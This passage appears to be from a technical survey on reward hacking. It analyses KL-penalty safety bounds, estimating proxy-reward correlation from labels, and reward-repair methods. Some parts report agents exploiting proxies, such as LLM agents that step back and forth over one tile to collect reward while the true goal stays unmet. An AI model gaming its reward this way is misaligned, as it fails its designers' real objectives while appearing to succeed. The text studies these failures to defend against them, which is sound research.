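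Total variation is already proportional to the size of the change. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves a lemma that adds a factor for the horizon, 2γ/(1 − γ). The summed absolute change in the shares of time spent in each state is at most this factor times the total variation between the action probabilities, averaged over the reference policy's states. In the four-state example, the factor is 198 and the average is 0.00125, so the limit is 0.25, compared with an actual change of 0.083.

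The proxy's error in this example always lies between −2 and 2, so the average error can rise by at most 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The proxy gain is only 0.083, so the designer can't certify the change as safe. An action penalty with this horizon factor is therefore a valid safeguard if the designer can bound the error in every state.

### How loose the classical bounds become

Horizon factors come from the older problem of deciding how far to trust an estimate of improvement made with the old policy's data, which involves only one reward. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration (2002) limits each update by mixing a small fraction of a new policy into the old one. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) extended their improvement guarantee to general policy changes. Its bound subtracts from the estimated improvement a penalty of 4εγ/(1 − γ)² times the largest action KL in any state. Here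 ε limits how much better or worse one action can be than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 39,600ε.

Practical trust-region methods cap the average KL at some δ instead. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that such a step can lower the return by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the largest average advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 1,400ε. If ε were a tenth of the range of single-step rewards, the bound would be 140 times that range. But when returns are not scaled by (1 − γ), two policies' returns can differ by at most 100 times the range, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

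*ACPO* (2023) points out that these bounds break down as γ approaches 1. Language-model training normally has no discounting, and there the maximum number of tokens T plays a role similar to 1/(1 − γ), according to *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate that with 4,096 tokens and a KL of at most 0.0001 per token, the classical bound on the estimate's error is 1,677 for a reward between 0 and 1. Their own bounds reduce this to between 4 and 8 under further assumptions about the divergence of whole responses. They describe their guarantees as non-vacuous, but these figures are still too large to be informative. With the same cap per token, their KL-based bound falls below 1 only if the total KL of a response is below about 0.00015.

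A designer who only wants to limit the loss of true reward can avoid most of this looseness by measuring whole responses. The KL divergences at successive tokens add up, so a cap of 0.0001 per token limits the total to 0.41 over 4,096 tokens. Pinsker's inequality, which says that total variation is at most √(KL/2), limits the total variation between the two distributions of responses to 0.45. The average of any reward between 0 and 1, including the unknown true reward, can therefore fall by at most 0.45. This limit grows with the square root of the response length instead of with its square.

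### One prompt, one response

For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, the two penalties are the same. Both policies face the same distribution of prompts, so the probability of each prompt cancels in the ratio of their occupancies, leaving the ratio of their response probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Lemma A.6 that, in this setting, every f-divergence between occupancies equals the same divergence between response probabilities, averaged over prompts.

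Treating each token as a separate action preserves the equality for KL. The state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it, so the log occupancy ratio is the sum of the log token ratios. Lemma A.7 states that the occupancy KL equals the discounted sum of the token KLs, without the factor (1 − γ) that turns the sum into an average. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) states the undiscounted version, in which penalizing KL in each state is equivalent to penalizing KL over full trajectories.

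Over a long response, χ² divergence can grow much faster than KL divergence, because KL adds from token to token while 1 + χ² multiplies. If every token has a χ² of 0.01, a response of 1,000 tokens has a χ² of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, or about 21,000, while its KL is about 5. A designer who uses Theorem 5.1 must therefore calculate χ² from the probabilities of whole responses, since multiplying the average χ² per token by the length would give only 10.

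### Conversations and tools

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the occupancy KL and action KL penalties to differ when language models train on multi-turn conversations or tool use. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the full transcript, including everything the environment has returned. Under this definition, the environment's probabilities cancel from the occupancy ratio because they are the same under both policies, even if the environment is random. Occupancy KL therefore still equals summed action KL, and Lemma A.7's requirement of a deterministic environment is stronger than necessary.

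This leads to a bound for any environment, derived for this reference. Treating the full history as the state makes the summed action KL equal to the occupancy KL over histories. Merging histories that lead to the same state can't raise KL, so the sum is at least as large as the ordinary occupancy KL. A designer can therefore use the sum in place of the occupancy KL in the KL bound for light-tailed errors.

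In the four-state example, errors between −2 and 2 are sub-Gaussian with s = 2. The summed KL is 0.033, so the average error can rise by at most 2 × √(2 × 0.033) = 0.51, and the bound doesn't certify the change. Using the average KL of 0.0003 would lower the limit to 0.05 and wrongly certify a true gain of 0.03.

A small average KL per token can add up to a large total over a long task. *TeamTR* (2026), which trains teams of language models, caps this average and derives a limit on the shift in occupancy. An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens, which is enough for an agent to do in every run something the reference policy does once in 22,000 runs.

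Early changes also have more time to affect later steps. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore sets tighter limits on early tokens and adds a budget for accumulated drift. Shi and colleagues' method also gives early steps more weight. With ten steps and γ = 0.9, the weight is 1 on the first step, 0.37 on the sixth and 0.06 on the last.

Summing KL over steps can penalize harmless changes when the true reward depends on the state of files or a database, not on the transcript. An agent that rewords every command but leaves the same files behind has a large summed KL, although its occupancy over file states hasn't changed. An occupancy penalty on file states would allow the rewording, but it would be valid only if those states included everything the true reward depends on. For example, it could miss an agent that misled its user in conversation.

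### Evidence from agents

Recent experiments with language-model agents provide only indirect evidence on this question. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid worlds, using an action KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. One task rewards a boat for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden true reward measures progress around the track. The models learned to step back and forth over a single tile. At the two largest sizes, the observed reward reached about 22 while the hidden reward ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

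A small KL penalty didn't prevent the exploit. But the models started near the bottom of the scale on every task, so the result isn't clearly reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, which requires true reward to fall below the reference policy's. The study didn't test an occupancy penalty, and a strong penalty of either kind would have kept the models close to a policy that did badly.

An occupancy penalty may fail too. Opryshko and colleagues tested an occupancy KL penalty in four grid worlds, using agents without language models. In two of the worlds, the good policy did not rank first in any run, whatever the weight on the penalty.

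Other work tests methods that account for whole turns. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves an improvement bound whose penalty grows with the square of the number of turns. For ten turns and advantages of at most 1, a total variation of 0.05 per turn gives a penalty of 0.45. The paper's method outperformed strong baselines on search, tool-use and automation tasks, and Shi and colleagues reported similar success on simulated shopping, science and household tasks. Both groups measured success at the task itself and had no separate true reward that training could have lowered.

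## Where the correlation figure comes from

Every guarantee so far assumes that r or θ is known. A designer who could compute either one exactly would already know the true reward and wouldn't need a proxy. The designer therefore has to estimate it, and some natural estimates fail in the cases where the guarantee matters most.

### Labelling a sample

The direct way to estimate r is to sample state-action pairs from the reference policy's behaviour, have people judge the true reward of each pair, and correlate their labels with the proxy. The sample must follow the occupancy measure, which can be done, for example, by running the policy, ending the run after each step with probability 1 − γ, and labelling only the last pair. Neighbouring steps of the same run are usually dependent, so taking one pair per run also keeps the labels independent.

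In the example with actions A, B and C, the proxy is right about the two common actions and badly wrong about C, which the reference policy picks once in a thousand times. The real correlation is 0.88. Suppose the designer collects 500 labels, estimates r from them and trains with the penalty from Theorem 5.1. The result depends on how many times C turns up:

| Times C appears in 500 labels | Chance | Estimated r | Share of C after training | Actual gain |
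|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 1.00 | 100% | −10.4 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.78 | 0.8% | 0.86 |
| 2 or more | 9% | 0.61 or less | 0.7% or less | about 0.88 |

When C is missing from the 500 labels, the estimated r is exactly 1, so the penalty disappears and training picks C every time. The usual ways of calculating a margin of error don't help. For instance, resampling the labels gives a correlation of 1 every time. The designer would need about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of seeing C at least once.

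Choosing what to label works much better than labelling more. The designer can easily score 100,000 unlabelled choices with the proxy, and C will appear about 100 times with a conspicuously high score. One label for each action then gives the right correlation, because the designer already knows how often each action occurs. This wouldn't reveal a rare harmful action with an ordinary proxy score, but training is less likely to make such an action more common.

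The designer can also label the trained policy's behaviour. If the policy always picks C, one label is enough to reveal the problem. But the policy has to be run first, which is harmless when it drafts chatbot answers but may harm the patient when it controls an insulin pump.

People's labels can differ from the true reward too. Independent random mistakes lower the measured correlation, which is safe because it underestimates r. Mistakes that the labellers share with the proxy, such as a common weakness for flattering answers, raise it. If the labels have a correlation of 0.9 with both the proxy and the true reward, r could be anything from 0.62 to 1.

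Estimating θ requires labels from outside the reference policy's usual behaviour. With only three actions, three labels are enough, and they give θ = 152°, so no step is safe. Leaving out C would make θ appear to be zero.

### From a reward model's error to r

When the proxy is a learned reward model, a bound on its prediction error also gives a lower bound on the correlation r. If the model's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − ε (Laidlaw and colleagues, Lemma A.8).

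To prove a limit of this kind, let s be the proxy's standard deviation divided by the true reward's. The mean squared error includes the variance of the difference between the two rewards, so

ε ≥ 1 + s² − 2rs.

For a positive r, the right side is smallest when s = r, where it equals 1 − r². So whenever ε is below 1,

r ≥ √(1 − ε),

which is stronger than the published lemma. With ε = 0.25, the lemma guarantees a correlation of 0.75 and the sharper version guarantees 0.87. In the A, B and C example, ε is 0.23, and the two limits are 0.77 and 0.878, against a real correlation of 0.882. The sharper version also means that the penalty weight never needs to exceed σ_R̃ · √ε.

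The lemma requires the error over the reference policy's whole distribution, not over a sample. If C is missing from the test data, the measured error is zero and the lemma gives r = 1, which is the same mistake as before.

It also doesn't apply directly to most reward models for chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues consider a model that fits numerical rewards by least squares, whereas chatbot reward models usually learn from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. These comparisons don't determine how the scores for one prompt should relate to those for another, so a model can predict every comparison well and still have a large squared error.

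### What a valid lower limit would need

Theorem 5.1 still holds if the designer underestimates r, so a lower confidence limit on r is enough. That limit must account for outcomes missing from the sample, which requires the designer to bound how bad those outcomes could be.

Suppose the proxy and the true reward can never differ by more than D on any state-action pair, and n independent labels all match the proxy. If the two rewards disagreed on more than 3/n of the reference policy's behaviour, a run of n matching labels would happen less than 5% of the time. So with 95% confidence, the mean squared error is at most 3D²/n, and

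r ≥ √(1 − 3D²/(n · σ_R²)).

The designer also needs a lower limit on σ_R², but this is easier to get, because an unseen outcome can raise the variance greatly and can hardly lower it. In the example, labels on A and B alone put it at about 0.25. With D = 8, the real size of the error on C, the formula gives:

| Labels, all matching the proxy | Lower limit on r |
|---|---|
| 500 | None |
| 1,000 | 0.48 |
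| 3,000 | 0.86 |

The designer cannot establish any positive limit from 500 matching labels, even though the proxy looks perfect on those labels. If errors could be ten times as large, the designer would need a hundred times as many labels for the same limit.

Without any D, no number of labels is enough. A one-in-a-million outcome with an average proxy score and a true reward of −1,000,000 would lower r almost to zero, and a sample of 3,000 labels would miss it 99.7% of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues liked the correlation partly because it allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in rare situations. But certifying a correlation from a sample requires a limit on that difference, at least on the pairs that the reference policy visits.

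The confidence level also assumes that the designer fixed the proxy before looking at the labels. Trying fifty proxies on the same 3,000 labels and keeping the one with the best agreement would favour a proxy whose errors happened not to appear in the sample.

### Low average error, high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) examines whether a designer can rely on a reward model's low error instead of its correlation with the true reward. It measures harm by normalized regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable true return divided by the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. The paper proves that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which optimizing the model still gives high regret.

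In the A, B and C example, the proxy's average absolute error under the reference policy is only 0.008, while the true reward ranges from −5 to 1. Yet optimizing the proxy leads to C, the worst action, so the normalized regret is 100%.

For a single choice, the shortfall is at most the average error divided by the probability of the reference policy's rarest action, because that is the largest error on that action consistent with the average. In the example, this bound requires an average error of at most 0.0006 to keep regret below 10%. A language model gives some responses almost zero probability, so this kind of guarantee would require an average error too small to measure.

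Fluri and colleagues also show that similar problems persist when a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy. This doesn't contradict Theorem 5.1, which compares the trained policy with the reference policy. If r is correct, the theorem's penalty prevents the trained policy from doing worse than the reference. But the reference policy may already have high regret, and a strong penalty keeps the trained policy near it.

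Regret measured from the best policy also can't show whether training did any harm. Always choosing A has a normalized regret of 17%, which is worse than the usual reference policy's 8% but much better than a reference policy that mostly picks C. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this objection to regret measures in general in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They propose starting from the value attained if nobody deploys the agent, and grading the damage by how far the agent lowers it towards the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. In their grid-world example, these two values are 7.8 and 0, so an agent that lowers the value to 3.9 has removed half of the difference between them.

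### Setting r by choice

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that designers often build proxies from rules of thumb or from noisy, limited data, so the exact correlation is uncertain. They treat r as a setting, where a smaller r gives more robustness and a larger r gives the proxy more weight.

This is a reasonable way to express caution, but the theorem still holds only if the real correlation is at least as high as the setting. Tuning the setting doesn't ensure that. A designer who picks the setting with the highest proxy return will tend to choose the weakest penalty, and picking the one with the highest true return requires labels on each trained policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to select the best penalty weight they reported for each method. Their experiments therefore show what a well-chosen weight can achieve, but not how to find it without the true reward.

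Overestimating r can do much more harm than underestimating it. In the A, B and C example, setting r to 0.5 instead of 0.88 reduces how often the policy picks C from 1.1% to 0.7%, and the actual gain rises slightly, from 0.84 to 0.88. Setting r too high can lead the policy to pick C every time.

Setting r too low can still make training useless. If variation among responses to the same prompt makes up only 19% of the proxy's variance, training with r below 0.9 will return the reference policy unchanged, even if the proxy ranks every response correctly.

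Similarly, errors in θ do more harm in one direction than in the other. But in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, early stopping already lost a lot of reward with the exact angle, so there is little room for a large safety margin.

### When the link drifts

An estimate of r describes one reference policy in one environment, judged by one standard. It can become wrong even if the proxy stays the same. If conditions change so that the reference policy picks C six times in a thousand instead of once, r falls from 0.88 to 0.48. If new labellers replace the old ones and their judgements correlate at 0.9 with the earlier ones, r may fall as low as 0.59. Neither change necessarily affects the proxy return, so the designer has to keep collecting labels to detect them.

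Training itself can cause the largest shift. Suppose the designer trains in rounds and uses each round's policy as the next reference. With the correct r, the first round in the example produces a policy that picks B 98.9% of the time and C 1.1%. This policy improves the true return, but the correlation under it is exactly −1, because the proxy ranks C above B and the true reward ranks B above C. A second round that kept the old value of 0.88 would pick C every time. Each new reference policy therefore needs its own labels.

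### Buying information during training

The designer can ask for information during training, as needed, instead of settling r or θ once at the start. Karwowski and colleagues' procedure, for example, requests a better proxy whenever a step fails the early-stopping test. In the three-action example used to explain early stopping, training would pause at the first bend until the new proxy showed which of the first two actions was better. The test is certain to pass once θ is below about 5.5°, a quarter of the original 21.8°.

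The method assumes an oracle that always returns a valid bound on the angle, so it leaves the problem of estimating θ to the oracle. The proof gives no usable figure for the number of oracle requests. The published pseudocode also wrongly compares θ with an inner product of the policy's occupancies and the step's direction. It should compare the proxy gain per unit of distance with sin θ · ‖PR̃‖.

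*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses people's preferences and needs neither r nor θ. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction to the designer's proxy. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current, corrected proxy.
2. Show people pairs of trajectories, one from this policy and one from the reference policy, and ask which they prefer.
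3. Refit the correction to all the preferences so far.

The fitting rule discourages changes where the original proxy ranked a pair of trajectories correctly. Where it ranked a pair incorrectly, the rule favours lowering the reward of the trajectory people rejected over raising the reward of the one they preferred, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high somewhere.

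In the A, B and C example, the first round trains a policy that always picks C. People compare C with the reference policy's usual choices and reject C, the correction lowers C's reward, and the second round trains a policy that picks B. One or two comparisons are as useful as 3,000 random labels because the optimizer has already found the proxy's worst error. However, the first policy exploits the proxy, so the designer needs a simulator or some other place where that is safe. Karwowski and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem if its limit on θ is valid.

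The paper proves a regret bound for a variant with extra exploration. The total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the bound on the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. This bound matches that of the best earlier method for learning from preferences, up to a constant, so it doesn't prove that starting from a proxy reduces the amount of feedback needed.

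The bound assumes that a trajectory's true return is a weighted sum of known features and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It contains a factor that is about 150 if returns can reach 5 and about 22,000 if they can reach 10. If the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities, the bound has further terms that grow with the number of states.

The regret bound doesn't cover the simpler version used in the experiments, which omits the extra exploration. A separate theorem shows that if this version trains the same policy in two successive rounds, that policy's true return is at least the reference policy's. This is the same guarantee as in Theorem 5.1, but it doesn't need a correlation. It instead assumes noiseless preferences, a correction that fits all of them, and comparisons that cover every trajectory either policy can produce. The theorem also doesn't show that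 the policy will ever stop changing.

In simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin control and tomato watering, the repaired proxies produced policies that beat the reference policy. The method matched or outperformed every alternative, including Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties, even when the reference policy was randomly initialized. The preferences came from the simulators' true rewards, not from people, who would have had to compare insulin records of up to 5,760 steps. In the insulin task, training longer on the repaired proxy eventually lowered the true return, because the policy began to exploit errors that earlier policies had not revealed and the repair had not fixed.

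### How many bits does a safe proxy need?

That result raises the question of whether any amount of repair is enough against a strong enough optimizer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a proxy the designer must fix before the agent learns about its environment would need an impractical amount of information. They consider an agent that comes to know its environment perfectly and fully optimizes a reward that depends only on outcomes.

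They measure the proxy's content by the mutual information between it and the true reward, which is a lower limit on the length in bits of any fixed-length message from which the agent could construct the proxy. If the agent's expected true reward reaches a safety threshold V, Theorem 1 states that

information ≥ (1/p) · KL(V ‖ v).

Here v is the average true reward from optimizing an unrelated reward function, plus half its standard deviation. The KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. Each outcome has an average chance, over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The attainability p is the highest of these averages.

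The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know the environment. In the paper's simplest case, outcomes fall into 1/p groups, and only one group will be attainable. Since the designer doesn't know which one, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in nearly every group.

With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the KL term is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot of human feedback but not an impossible amount of data. Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure for a coding agent by assuming that a single safe outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the designer needs millions or billions of them. The theorem supports the terabyte assumption only if v is almost unimaginably small. Even if the true reward of arbitrary outcomes has a standard deviation of 0.001, the KL term at V = 0.5 stays below 5 bits.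 The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on p, which the paper illustrates but doesn't measure.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about any other, which rules out learning from examples. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and p becomes the chance that at least one outcome in a cell is attainable. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would remain tiny, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable together or not at all. This is doubtful for broad categories. A capable agent could cause some kind of power cut in almost any environment, even though each exact sequence of events is very unlikely to be attainable. If p were one half, the bound would be about 5 bits.

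For a proxy with little information, they propose limiting the optimizer. Theorem 3 states that for any positive number of bits, optimizing some proxy within that budget gives a better expected result than the best uninformed policy, provided that a strong enough KL penalty keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies. The theorem also assumes that these policies don't always turn out equally well. It doesn't give the required penalty strength or the size of the gain, and a measured r would be useful for estimating these.

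The argument applies only to proxies that the designer fixes in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy during use as another way to avoid the problem. In their simplest case, a designer who can wait until the agent knows which outcomes are attainable needs to describe only one group, so the factor 1/p disappears. Reward repair likewise reduces what people must provide by asking them only about behaviour that the optimizer has found.
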